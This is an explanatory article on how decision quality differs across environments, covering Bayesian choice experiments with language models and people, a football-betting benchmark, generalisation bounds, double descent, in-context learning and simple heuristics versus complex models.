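# How AI performance varies across decision environments: where learned decisions are efficient and where they go systematically wrong

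## What a decision environment is, and what counts as a good decision

A decision environment is the setting in which a person or a machine makes a choice. It includes the options, what the chooser knows about the odds, the feedback that follows, the number of steps, the amount of noise, and whether the rules stay the same. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how the quality of human decisions varies with the setting. Researchers now study the same question for machine-learning systems, which learn their decision rules from data, and for language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The answer matters to anyone who sees a system do well on one kind of problem and wants to use it on another.

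Two experiments illustrate how much AI performance can vary between decision environments. Mu, Rawat and colleagues (2025), in *Who is More Bayesian*, had language models guess which of two bingo cages a few balls came from, a problem with a known best answer. OpenAI's o1, which they examined only briefly, came close to 100 per cent of the best possible result; human subjects had reached a little over 96 per cent. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, had newer models bet a sum of money on a simulated 2023–24 English Premier League football season, using decades of match data and real bookmakers' odds. None of the five models made money on average over five runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best, losing 7.9 per cent, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2 per cent and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6 per cent.

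GPT-5.4 is a later model than o1, so outdated technology does not explain the gap. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the bookmakers' margin of about 5.3 per cent means that average forecasting loses money. Most of the rest comes from differences between the two settings.

### Learners and their policies

A policy, or decision rule, maps what the decision-maker observes to what it does. "If the clouds are dark, take an umbrella" is a policy. A learner is a procedure that uses data to choose a policy. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats all learning as selection. The designer supplies a set of candidate rules, such as every straight line that could divide sick patients from healthy ones on a chart, or every setting of the numbers inside a neural network. The learner tests candidates on examples with known answers and keeps one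 that does well. A candidate's score on these examples is only an estimate of its score on new cases, and a good score may be partly luck.

A classifier that learns to find tumours in mammograms is trained directly for the decision it will make. Each example pairs an image with the right answer, and training selects for what the hospital wants. By contrast, a language model's developers first select its internal numbers for success at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. The model becomes a decision-maker later, when somebody describes a situation to it and treats the reply as a choice. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, point out that people call a model irrational when its choices make no sense, even though it was trained to maximise something else. That account fits the models of 2023 better than current ones, because developers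 now also train for success at tasks such as software engineering, as Grady and colleagues remark. But users can ask a language model to decide almost anything, and many of those decisions will be far from what its developers trained it to do.

A language model also observes the wording of the request, so rephrasing it can change the model's choice. Language models can also build other learners. In the football test, the models wrote programs that fitted statistical forecasts to the match data, and then had to decide how much money to bet on those forecasts, so a bad bet could come from the forecast or from the amount staked.

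### How environments differ

Someone who buys one of 200 raffle tickets knows the chance of winning, but someone who buys a used car has to estimate the chance of a breakdown from whatever data she has. Such estimates improve slowly when results are noisy, meaning that luck affects them a lot, because she can learn little from one good or bad outcome.

Decision environments also differ in the feedback available. In Seldin's examples, an investor sees tomorrow's price of every share, including those she did not buy, so she can check every strategy she might have followed. A doctor sees only what happened under the treatment he chose, not what another would have done for that patient. He has to try treatments to learn about them, which means some patients get the worse one. In other environments, feedback comes years later or not at all.

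Decision environments differ in whether one choice affects later ones. Treating one patient does not change the next patient's condition, but each treatment of the same patient changes the condition that the next one must address, so these choices require planning. Environments also differ in the number of possible states (the distinct situations a chooser could face), from a handful in a guessing game to more than any computer can list in chess. Some include other players who react to the chooser's decisions. Spammers rewrite their messages to get past a filter, for example, whereas the weather does not react to a forecast. Finally, the rules may stay fixed or change over time. A knight moves the same way in every game of chess, as Grady and colleagues observe, but an athlete's ability changes after a long injury.

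A problem is complex when it has many states or steps, uncertain when the chooser does not know the odds, and unstable when the rules change. People often call all three kinds of problem "complex". In Seldin's example, a mouse heading for a safe slice of pizza may know exactly what every step does and still have to work out the route, so its problem has some complexity and no uncertainty. A slot machine with an unknown but constant payout rate is uncertain but hardly complex. A commuter choosing between two familiar roads while roadworks come and go faces mostly instability. Chess is extremely complex, but it involves no chance and its rules never change. Betting on a season of football is complex, uncertain and unstable, so a bad result there does not by itself show which of these caused it.

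### Four yardsticks

The strictest standard is the highest expected payoff. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and dark clouds appear on 80 per cent of rainy mornings and 20 per cent of dry ones. Bayes' rule combines these figures into the chance of rain on a dark morning:

P(rain | dark clouds) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

Expected utility combines that chance with how bad each outcome is to choose an action. If getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected disutility of 0.63 × 5, or about 3.2, against 1 for taking it, so taking it is better. Maximising expected utility can differ from maximising expected money. A gambler with a 60 per cent chance of winning each even-money bet maximises expected money by staking everything every time, but has only a 0.6 per cent chance of having any left after ten bets. The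 Kelly criterion, from which KellyBench takes its name, instead maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which here means staking a fifth of the gambler's money on each bet. The payoff yardstick measures how bad a mistake is, which the other three yardsticks do less well or not at all. But it requires knowing both the odds and the payoffs, and few people know both outside casinos and laboratories.

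When nobody can say what a good outcome is worth, we can still check whether decisions are consistent. A diner who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup would pay a little for each swap and end up with the dish he started with, having lost money. Inconsistent beliefs can lose money in a similar way, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of a dry day at 60 per cent should be willing to pay 60p for each of two tickets, one worth £1 if it rains and one worth £1 if it does not. She would spend £1.20 and collect £1 whatever the weather. Economists work in the other direction, starting from a person's purchases and testing whether they fit any stable set of tastes, an approach called revealed preference. Consistency can be tested without knowing the right answer, but a policy that always picks the worst option also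 passes the test.

In a solved game, we can judge decisions against perfect play. Anyone with patience can work out the best move in every position of noughts and crosses. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, note that even the best engines cannot find it in the large majority of positions. The exceptions are mainly endgames with very few pieces left. In other positions, a strong engine has to serve as the benchmark. They compared professionals' moves with those of an engine of roughly human strength and used a far stronger engine to judge both. The professionals' moves were not always worse when they differed from the human-strength engine's, and their faster moves, which differed more often, tended to be better. Disagreement with an imperfect benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.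 Even perfect play is an incomplete standard because it assumes a perfect opponent, so it cannot distinguish between two drawing moves when one sets a trap for a weaker player.

Comparing an AI with people is easy to understand, as when a satnav's route across town is faster than an experienced taxi driver's, and it directly helps in deciding whether to hand over a job. But the comparison doesn't show how far either is from the best possible performance, and both may make the same mistake. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi add that the comparison has to be "species-fair", because a test that suits one side's abilities can make the other look incompetent when it has merely performed badly on that test. Mu and colleagues point out that studies of machine diagnosis often score answers against a panel of physicians, since most cases have no objective record of the correct diagnosis. A machine therefore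 loses marks when it sees something the panel missed.

### Efficiency, and two kinds of error

Efficiency is the expected payoff of a policy divided by the expected payoff of the best policy in the same environment. Mu and colleagues prefer it to accuracy, the share of choices that match the best ones, because accuracy gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose there are ten guesses, and the better answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right in five of them and a 55 per cent chance in the other five. The best policy averages 7.5 correct guesses. Two players who each depart from it once both have an accuracy of 90 per cent. If one departs on a hard case, that player averages 7.4 correct guesses, an efficiency of about 99 per cent. The other departs on an easy case and averages 6.6, an efficiency of 88 per cent. High efficiencies should be read with some care, because flipping a coin in this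 example would average five correct guesses, which is already an efficiency of 67 per cent. The useful comparison is therefore with 67 per cent rather than zero.

Efficiency gives the size of a loss and leaves its pattern open. A systematic error recurs in the same direction in similar cases, whereas random error scatters. Mu and colleagues separate the two with an equation for what a person or a model comes to believe:

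log posterior odds = b₀ + b₁ × (log-likelihood ratio) + b₂ × (log prior odds) + noise

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, b₀ is zero, b₁ and b₂ are both one, and there is no noise. If b₂ is smaller than b₁, the decision maker puts too much weight on the evidence, and if b₂ is larger, too much on prior expectations. These are systematic errors, while the noise term is random error.

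In the umbrella example, a walker who ignores how often it rains, and so has a b₂ of zero, will put the chance of rain on a dark morning at 80 per cent instead of 63. She still makes the right decision, which is to take the umbrella. Suppose she then moves to a dry town where it rains one day in fifty. If the clouds are as informative as before, the true chance of rain on a dark morning is about 7.5 per cent. She should now leave the umbrella at home, but the same flaw in her policy makes her carry it every dark morning.

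Averaging many attempts reduces random error but not systematic error, so the distinction matters for a machine that gives the same kind of answer to thousands of users. Which kind of error occurs can depend on how the question is asked. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) studied people choosing between options that are hard to compare, such as a phone plan with a low monthly fee and expensive data against one with a high fee and cheap data. Subjects were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when a problem was repeated if its tradeoffs were the most pronounced than if they were the least. In their model, this difficulty causes random error when people choose between two options, but systematic error when they value an option against a list of prices, because it pulls their valuations towards the middle of the list.

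### Small worlds and large ones

The main objection to judging decisions by a calculated optimum is that the optimum can be calculated only in a small world, where the chooser can list every relevant state, action and consequence beforehand. Later writers call all other worlds large worlds. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility much of its modern form, made this point himself. He thought it beyond human power to plan even a picnic or a game of chess by comparing every possible policy in advance.

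Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and computer science, based a different account of good decisions on such limits. Under his bounded rationality, people with limited time, knowledge and computing power "satisfice". A flat-hunter, for example, decides what would be good enough and takes the first flat that meets that standard. Katsikopoulos (2024), in *Human and Artificial Decision Making*, stresses that Simon was concerned with robustness as well as saving effort. Simon held that uncertainty "places a premium on robust adaptive procedures", because a strategy finely tuned to one precisely known environment may do poorly in the actual one. Under bounded optimality, a version for machines, a program meets the standard if it does as well as any program could on the same hardware. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find this the most attractive standard in principle but concede that it is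 hard to attain.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further, arguing that a rule is rational or irrational only relative to an environment, and that ignoring information can be the better policy. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, defend this view, called ecological rationality, against the rival programme of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which catalogued departures from the optimum as biases. They cite evidence that simple rules sometimes predict new cases better than elaborate statistics do. They also complain that experimenters pick unusual problems, on which competing theories disagree most, and then draw conclusions about human reason in general. Similarly, a language model's error rate on puzzles chosen to mislead people is a poor guide to its error rate on ordinary requests, and vice versa.

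These objections limit where the calculated optimum applies, but they don't replace it. Mu and colleagues can measure loss objectively because a random device with stated odds chose the cage, so their model of the environment is exact and Savage's worry doesn't apply. Gigerenzer's side also needs a measure of success before it can claim that a simple rule wins, and it uses accuracy on new data. That measure shows which of two policies did better, but a known optimum is needed to show how far each fell short of the best possible result.

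Football betting has no such optimum, so nobody can calculate the models' efficiency there. Grady and colleagues instead scored the models on a 52-point scale of good practice drawn up by people with experience at betting funds. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with 26.5 per cent. A cruder comparison is with a player who stakes as little as possible. The rules required at least one bet on each of 120 matchdays and allowed penny stakes, so a player who bet one penny each matchday could lose at most £1.20 of the simulation's starting £220, or about half of one per cent. On average, every model lost more than that. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the simulation covered a single season, all five runs of each model used the same matches, and three of the 25 runs ended in profit. Neither comparison shows how much a better policy could have earned.

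## When a statistical learner generalises well

Someone who tries a thousand betting systems on last season's football results will probably find one that would have made money, but it may not make money next season. Every statistical learner faces a similar problem, because it keeps a rule that made few errors on its training examples, while its user cares about errors on new cases. The learner generalises well when the two error rates are low and close together.

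### From training error to error on new cases

Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition after letting each candidate shoot once. A poor archer occasionally hits the bull's-eye. With five candidates this rarely matters, but with thousands of poor ones, somebody will almost certainly hit it by luck and be chosen. Similarly, the more rules a learner tries, the more likely it is that a bad one fits the training examples by chance.

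The size of this danger can be calculated. Take one rule, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and test it on n cases. The share it gets wrong is an average of n independent outcomes, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to lie from the true error rate:

P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

If there are H rules, the chance that at least one of them has a gap of ε or more is at most H times as large. Setting that chance equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives a bound for all H rules at once. With probability at least 1 − d,

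gap ≤ √( ln(2H/d) / 2n )

Because the bound covers every rule in the set, it covers whichever one the learner picks.

Suppose a learner searches a million rules and we accept a 5 per cent chance of being misled, so that H is 1,000,000 and d is 0.05. The logarithm is then about 17.5. With 10,000 training examples, the gap is at most √(17.5/20,000), or about 3 percentage points, so a rule that is wrong on 10 per cent of the examples will be wrong on between 7 and 13 per cent of new cases. With 100 examples, the gap could be 30 points, which makes the training error almost useless as a guide. For a single rule fixed in advance, the gaps would be at most 1.4 and 14 points. Searching a million rules therefore only about doubles the gap, and halving it takes four times as many examples.

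The same arithmetic applies when developers use held-back data to choose between finished models. If they compare twenty models on 1,000 held-back cases, each model's score could be off by about 6 points, so a 2-point lead may be due to chance.

All of this assumes that the training examples and the new cases come independently from the same distribution. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where its accuracy could drop dramatically even though both are in English. A lack of independence can be harder to notice. If a hospital's 10,000 scans come from 100 patients, with 100 scans each, the useful number of examples may be nearer 100, and the margin nearer 30 points than 3.

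Even when the assumption holds, the bound applies only to the average over all cases. A tumour detector with a 3 per cent error rate could be wrong about every patient with a condition that affects one in fifty.

### Error that no learner can remove

Some error would remain even with unlimited data. In the umbrella example, where it rains on three days in ten and the morning sky is misleading one time in five, the most accurate rule is to forecast rain on dark mornings and no rain on clear ones. This rule is wrong on the 14 per cent of days that start dark and stay dry, and on the 6 per cent that start clear and turn wet. The total, 20 per cent, is the lowest error rate possible for a forecaster who sees only the sky, and statisticians call it the Bayes error. A barometer might reduce it, because the Bayes error depends on what the forecaster can observe.

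The rest of a learner's error has two sources, which are easiest to separate when the learner predicts a number and loses the square of its mistake. Imagine a bakery that sells 100 loaves on an average Saturday, with chance variation of about 10 loaves either way, which is a variance of 100. One forecasting method is simple and ignores some of what makes Saturdays different. Depending on which past weeks the baker feeds into it, it forecasts 94 or 96 loaves, equally often. The other method is elaborate and forecasts 90 or 110, again depending on the weeks. Bias is the distance between a method's average forecast and the true average, and variance is the scatter of its forecasts from one training sample to another:

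expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

simple method: 25 + 1 + 100 = 126

elaborate method: 0 + 100 + 100 = 200

The simple method wins although its forecasts are always too low. With four times as many weeks of data, the variance of each method would typically shrink to a quarter. The totals would then be 125.25 for the simple method and 125 for the elaborate one, so the order would reverse. Whether an elaborate model is worth having therefore depends on how much data there is, as well as on how complicated the world is. (Variance here means scatter between training samples. The scatter between a language model's repeated answers to one question is a different quantity.)

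Very large neural networks do not fit the general lesson that textbooks used to draw from this. The lesson was that as a model gets more flexible, its bias falls and its variance rises, so its error on new cases should follow a U-shaped curve, with the best model somewhere in the middle.

### Why very large networks generalise

A neural network with a million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 32 bits, has 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. If we count each setting as a rule and train the network on a million examples, the bound above allows a gap of more than 300 percentage points. Error rates cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing here.

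Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that an image-recognition network could perfectly memorise random labels for its training photographs, so the bound does not merely overstate what such networks could do. Yet the same kind of network, trained on correct labels, recognised new photographs well.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, described what happens to error as models grow past the bottom of the U. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, leaving the first layer random and varying the number of features. Error on new digits fell and then rose, as the textbooks predicted. At 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training image exactly, the network had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the lowest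 point of the original U. This pattern is called double descent.

They explain this by the number of ways to fit the data. When a model has barely enough features to fit every example, it must use every feature, including irrelevant ones, and the fitted curve swings wildly between the data points. When it has far more than enough, infinitely many combinations fit perfectly, and the procedure can choose a smooth one. In this experiment the researchers chose the combination with the smallest coefficients. In a small illustration with ten data points, going from 40 features to 4,000 cut the overall size of the coefficients from about 695 to 159, and the curve became visibly smoother. In terms of the bakery example, variance rises sharply where the fit first becomes exact and then shrinks again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this contradicts only the assumption that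 variance always rises with model size, not the bias-variance equation itself.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this requires a new theory. His simplest example is a curve-fitting model that can use powers of x up to the fifteenth, with a penalty that grows with the power. The model fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but it can still bend as much as needed to fit data that don't. In his tests, it matched or beat both a rigid curve and an unpenalised flexible one on small and large datasets. He calls such a graded preference a soft inductive bias and argues that large networks have one too.

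An old refinement of the bound makes this precise. Instead of treating all H rules equally, we give each rule h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to no more than one. With probability at least 1 − d,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2n )

If all the weights are 1/H, this is the earlier bound without the 2, because it covers only errors larger than expected. But we can give more weight to rules that take less space to describe. Suppose the million-parameter network, once trained, can be compressed to a 1,000-byte file by a method chosen in advance. With a million examples, the margin falls from over 300 percentage points to about 5. Wilson cites a calculation of this kind for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 95 per cent confidence, the network's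 error was at most 16.6 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for random guessing.

This only partly answers the claim that theory cannot account for large networks. Researchers can calculate the guarantee only after training and compressing a network, so they can confirm that this particular network found a simple rule but not explain why training led to it. Belkin and colleagues suspected that common training methods favour small coefficients. Wilson thinks the networks themselves matter more. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random, kept the first that fitted the data, and still got competitive results on new cases. He argues that settings that generalise well take up more of a large network's parameter space than those that don't. He concedes that researchers still don't know why larger networks can be compressed more after training.

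Researchers also disagree about the peak in the middle. *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning* (2025) hypothesises that it appears only when two kinds of complexity share one axis, such as the size of each decision tree and the number of trees whose predictions are averaged. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, attribute much of it to choosing a single best-fitting network when the data leave many networks plausible. They trained image networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced at random. The best possible prediction is then a 10 per cent chance for each class, which gives a loss of about 2.30 (ln 10) on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. At the width where they reported the comparison, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.66 because they were confidently wrong. Averaging the predictions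 of many networks from a noisy training method that approximates Bayesian inference reduced the loss to 2.30. At least in this artificial case, the peak came from how the learner used the data rather than from a limit in the data.

The double descent peak may matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent is generally absent from studies of how language models improve with size, and that there is no reason to expect it where developers use the usual safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early. Many language models also have too few parameters to memorise all their training text, so they never get past the peak.

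What those studies do find is a smooth improvement, which researchers call a scaling law. In the best-known version, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 with a language model called Chinchilla, the average error in predicting the next piece of text is roughly

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. E stays, and it plays the part of the Bayes error for text. Wilson notes that compression bounds are compatible with such laws. But a scaling law describes average error on more text of the same kind, and a lower average need not mean better decisions in any particular setting.

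### Why no learner is best in every environment

A preference for simple rules helps only where simple rules are accurate. Seldin imagines a learner that must use students' ID numbers to predict whether their birthdays fall on odd or even dates. Suppose a university has 200 students and the learner sees the birthdays of 100. It can find a rule that fits all 100, because its candidates include every assignment of odd and even to the 200 numbers. For the other 100 students it can only guess, so its expected error over the whole university is 25 per cent.

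If every assignment is equally likely, each unseen student is as likely to be odd as even, whatever the first 100 looked like, so every learner gets half of the unseen students right on average. A learner that does better than this on some assignments must do worse on others. David Wolpert proved general versions of this result in the 1990s, which became known as no-free-lunch theorems.

The theorems average over all conceivable worlds, nearly all of which have no pattern to find, but the real world is more orderly. Wilson cites evidence that real data and the rules large networks learn both tend to have short descriptions, which would explain why one kind of network succeeds at so many tasks. The theorems still rule out the common informal argument that a learner's success in one environment is enough to show it will succeed in another. That conclusion also requires some reason to think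 the two environments share a structure that suits the learner.

Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, tested this kind of fit with simulated people who chose between pairs of options. Some had an ideal value for each attribute, like a buyer who wants a medium-sized car. Others compared the options on the most important attribute and considered other attributes only if the difference was too small to notice. The study used four learners to predict the choices. The more flexible ones generally beat multinomial logistic regression, a standard method that assumes a fixed form. A model that scores options by a weighted sum of their attributes can represent a preference for larger or smaller cars but not for medium ones, however many choices it is trained on.

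### How varied training produces Bayesian behaviour

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. A single trained network can therefore adapt to new environments to some extent, without someone having to choose a new learner for each one.

Suppose developers train a transformer to predict coin flips. Half of the coins are fair and half land heads 90 per cent of the time, and the network never learns which kind it has. After three heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives an 85 per cent chance that the coin is biased, so the best forecast of another head is

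0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

A forecast of 84 per cent has the lowest average error over the training coins, so training that minimises average error pushes the network towards that figure, even though nobody programmed in Bayes' rule. In general, the best forecast weights the prediction for each possible task by the probability of that task given the examples so far, with the mixture of tasks in training as the prior.

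The same network can fail on a coin that was not in its training mixture, such as one that lands heads only 10 per cent of the time. Of the two coins in the mixture, the fair one is nearer to this coin. If the network follows Bayes' rule with the mixture as its prior, the probability it assigns to the fair coin will approach 1, and it will keep forecasting a 50 per cent chance of heads however many tails come up.

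Allan Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that more varied training can overcome this. They trained small transformers to fit straight-line relationships from examples. Networks trained on few distinct relationships behaved as if no others existed, but those trained on more than a certain number also solved relationships they had never seen. The paper's title calls this "non-Bayesian" because the networks departed from the best forecast for their limited set of training tasks. Their predictions were close to those of a Bayesian who expects any relationship from the wider population.

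Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) later found a similar change in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, using a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks, and also for some curved relationships. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a transformer's forecasts generally got closer to the ideal Bayesian forecast as the number of training prompts or the length of each prompt grew, and with enough training they matched it almost exactly. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of documents and topics. When the topics are diverse enough, the general ability appears first and later gives way to knowledge of the specific topics in training. Greater diversity makes the general phase last longer.

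These are small networks in environments that researchers designed, and the evidence for full-sized language models is weaker. *Learning Source Structure* (2026), a review of the literature, cautions that a low average error does not prove Bayesian behaviour. A Bayesian also cannot expect her own forecast to drift in a known direction, since she would already have adjusted it. Research from 2024 found that language models of the time violated this condition. It is therefore safer to read "approximately Bayesian" as describing how a network behaves on the family of tasks it was trained on.

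### Where simple rules win

The bakery example suggests that a crude rule can beat a sophisticated one when data are scarce. *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*, published in Behavioral Scientist, describes how Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein tested this in 20 environments, including school dropout rates and the fertility of fish. To decide which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, their simple rule, take-the-best, first compares the schools on the clue that has been most reliable. If that clue is attendance, the rule picks the school with lower attendance and ignores everything else. It moves to the next clue only if the schools are equal. They compared take-the-best with multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every clue and adds up the weighted clues. Take-the-best did better than regression or equally well, depending on the exact set-up.

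Ignoring clues gives take-the-best some bias, but it has no exact weights to estimate, so its predictions depend less on which schools happen to be in the sample. The structure of ordinary problems may also help. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had Claude 2, a language model from 2023, generate about 10,000 realistic categorisation problems, such as sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy. Most of the problems had a roughly linear structure and only a few features that mattered much, as did the real datasets used for comparison. A rule that ignores most clues loses little accuracy on such problems.

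Google Flu Trends is a more extreme example. Launched in 2008, it estimated current flu levels in the United States from Google searches. It missed the first wave of swine flu in 2009, later overestimated flu levels badly, and stopped publishing estimates in 2015. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that it was less accurate than a forecast based on one data point, the most recent official figure for the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness. Flu levels usually change only modestly from week to week, so the latest figure is usually close to the current level, whereas people also search for flu when it is in the news.

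A better rival would have used both the searches and the latest official figure, so this result does not show that search data are worthless. Some of Google's errors also came from changes in the environment rather than from overfitting. Still, the result shows that a complicated forecast should have to beat a trivial one before anyone relies on it. For this reason, Katsikopoulos and Canellas (2022), in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, propose simple rules as a standard benchmark, except in tasks such as recognising images and speech, where they do not question the success of complex models.

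One of their examples is less convincing. They criticise the statistician Nate Silver's model for giving Hillary Clinton a 71.4 per cent chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election. But a candidate with a 28.6 per cent chance should win more than a quarter of such elections, so a single result is very little evidence against the forecast.

Defenders of complex models also reply more broadly that multiple regression was a weak benchmark. Regularisation, a penalty on large or numerous weights, reduces variance without discarding any clue entirely, which is why Wilson's penalised curve did well on small datasets. TabPFN, a transformer for data in tables, goes further by pretraining on millions of artificial datasets. It then treats the rows of a real table as examples in a prompt. Such systems are called tabular foundation models. Its developers, Noah Hollmann and colleagues, reported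 in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025) that TabPFN outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (2025), Reuter, Rudner and colleagues used related ideas to estimate the full range of plausible parameter values in common statistical models. Their results on real datasets were about as good as those of the leading conventional methods.

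These results weaken the case for simple rules on small tables but do not settle it, because a pretrained model depends on its artificial training datasets resembling the real one. A flu forecast based on one number requires only that next week be much like this one.

### Conditions for generalising well

A learned policy is most likely to work on new cases when:

- The new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, and the examples are independent enough for their number to mean something.
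- The examples cover the range of cases that the policy will meet. When Jagadish and colleagues trained a network on realistic numerical relationships, its squared error was 0.0022 outside the range of the examples it saw, against 0.0017 within it.
- The recorded answers are correct. Wilson shows a flexible statistical model that fits wrongly labelled photographs perfectly, but whose accuracy on new ones falls steadily as the share of wrong labels rises.
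- Chance has little influence on the outcomes, or there are enough examples to average it out. In the simulations by Cao and colleagues, performance generally improved by up to 55 per cent as the simulated people chose less randomly, and by 6 to 96 per cent as the number of training choices grew.
- The learner's built-in preferences suit the structure of the problem, as a preference for few clues suits school dropout rates and no preference at all suits birthdays and ID numbers.

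## One-off choices with a known best answer

Someone who knows the options, the odds and the payoffs has nothing left to learn about the environment, so a bad choice must come from their policy rather than from scarce data or a changed world. The bingo-cage problem that Mu and colleagues studied is an example.

### Two cages and six balls

In the original experiments with people, the experimenter used a die or similar device to pick cage A or cage B out of sight. He drew several balls from that cage, replacing each one before drawing the next, and showed the subjects the results. The subjects knew how likely each cage was to be picked and what mix of balls it held, and many of them had to name the cage that the balls probably came from. Nobody told them after each round whether they were right, so they had little reason to change their policy.

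Suppose that two-thirds of the balls in cage A are red, against half in cage B. Cage A has a prior probability of one-third, and there are six draws. If f(A) and f(B) are the chances of getting the observed number of red balls from each cage, Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of A, meaning its probability once we have seen the balls:

P(A | balls) = (1/3 × f(A)) / (1/3 × f(A) + 2/3 × f(B))

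With four red balls, f(A) is about 0.33 and f(B) about 0.23, so the posterior probability of cage A is about 0.41. The right answer is B, even though four out of six is exactly the mix in cage A. With five red balls, the posterior is about 0.58 and the right answer is A.

If the chooser picks A with probability c, her chance of being right is

win = c × P(A | balls) + (1 − c) × (1 − P(A | balls))

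Mu and colleagues call this the win function. Its average over all possible draws is the policy's win rate, and dividing that by the win rate of Bayes' rule gives the policy's efficiency. These are the results for five policies in the example:

| Policy | Where it goes wrong | Agreement with Bayes' rule | Win rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow Bayes' rule | Nowhere | 100% | 71% | 100% |
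| Ignore the prior | Four red balls | 73% | 66% | 93% |
| Ignore the balls and always pick B | Five or six red balls | 81% | 67% | 94% |
| Follow Bayes' rule, except with three red balls | Three red balls | 72% | 58% | 81% |
| Flip a coin | Half of all cases | 50% | 50% | 70% |

A chooser who ignores the prior agrees with Bayes' rule about as often as one who errs at three red balls, but loses far less. The first chooser errs at four red balls, where the less likely cage still has a 41 per cent chance of being the right one. At three red balls that chance is only 26 per cent, so the mistake leads to a larger loss on average.

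The table also shows that an efficiency in the low nineties is not impressive here, because a chooser can reach it without looking at the balls.

### Weighing the prior against the evidence

Base-rate neglect means giving the evidence too much weight compared with the prior, or base rate, and conservatism means giving it too little. A doctor neglects the base rate if she diagnoses a very rare disease because the symptoms fit it well, and she is conservative if a strongly positive test hardly changes her mind. In Mu and colleagues' equation for beliefs, b₁ is larger than b₂ under base-rate neglect and smaller than b₂ under conservatism.

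Their full model, a structural logit, adds a step from beliefs to choices:

P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2q) / s))

Here q is the probability the chooser assigns to cage A, and s measures how erratically she acts on it. If s is 0.1, she picks A about 83 per cent of the time when she assigns it a probability of 58 per cent, and almost always when she assigns it 90 per cent. An older model, in which subjects guessed at random as often in easy cases as in hard ones, fitted the human data worse.

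The bias has to be fairly large before it causes wrong choices. In the example, the log-likelihood ratio at four red balls is 0.34 and the log prior odds are −0.69, so a chooser with no other flaws will pick A wrongly only if b₁ is more than twice b₂. At five red balls the log-likelihood ratio is 1.03, and she will pick B wrongly only if b₂ is more than about one and a half times b₁. A smaller bias changes none of her choices. If she doubled both weights, she would still choose perfectly, but she would be overconfident, putting A at 66 per cent instead of 58 after five red balls. Choices are therefore much better evidence of the ratio of the weights than of their size.

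### What people did

The closest human comparison for the models is a group of 79 students at the University of Wisconsin. In six-ball rounds with the same cages as in the example, 82 per cent of their choices agreed with Bayes' rule, and their efficiency was 96.5 per cent. The prior probability of cage A was 30, 40, 60 or 70 per cent. If these four priors were equally common, a student who ignored the balls and always picked the cage with the higher prior would have had an efficiency of about 92 per cent. The students' improvement over that was only about half of what was possible using the balls.

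Some students also made opposite mistakes, which the average does not show. Mu and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their estimated weights. The largest group (44 per cent) neglected the base rate, with a weight of 2.48 on the evidence (b₁) and 1.39 on the base rate (b₂). Another 24 per cent were conservative, with weights of 1.25 and 2.27. The remaining 32 per cent weighted the two nearly equally and made the least erratic choices.

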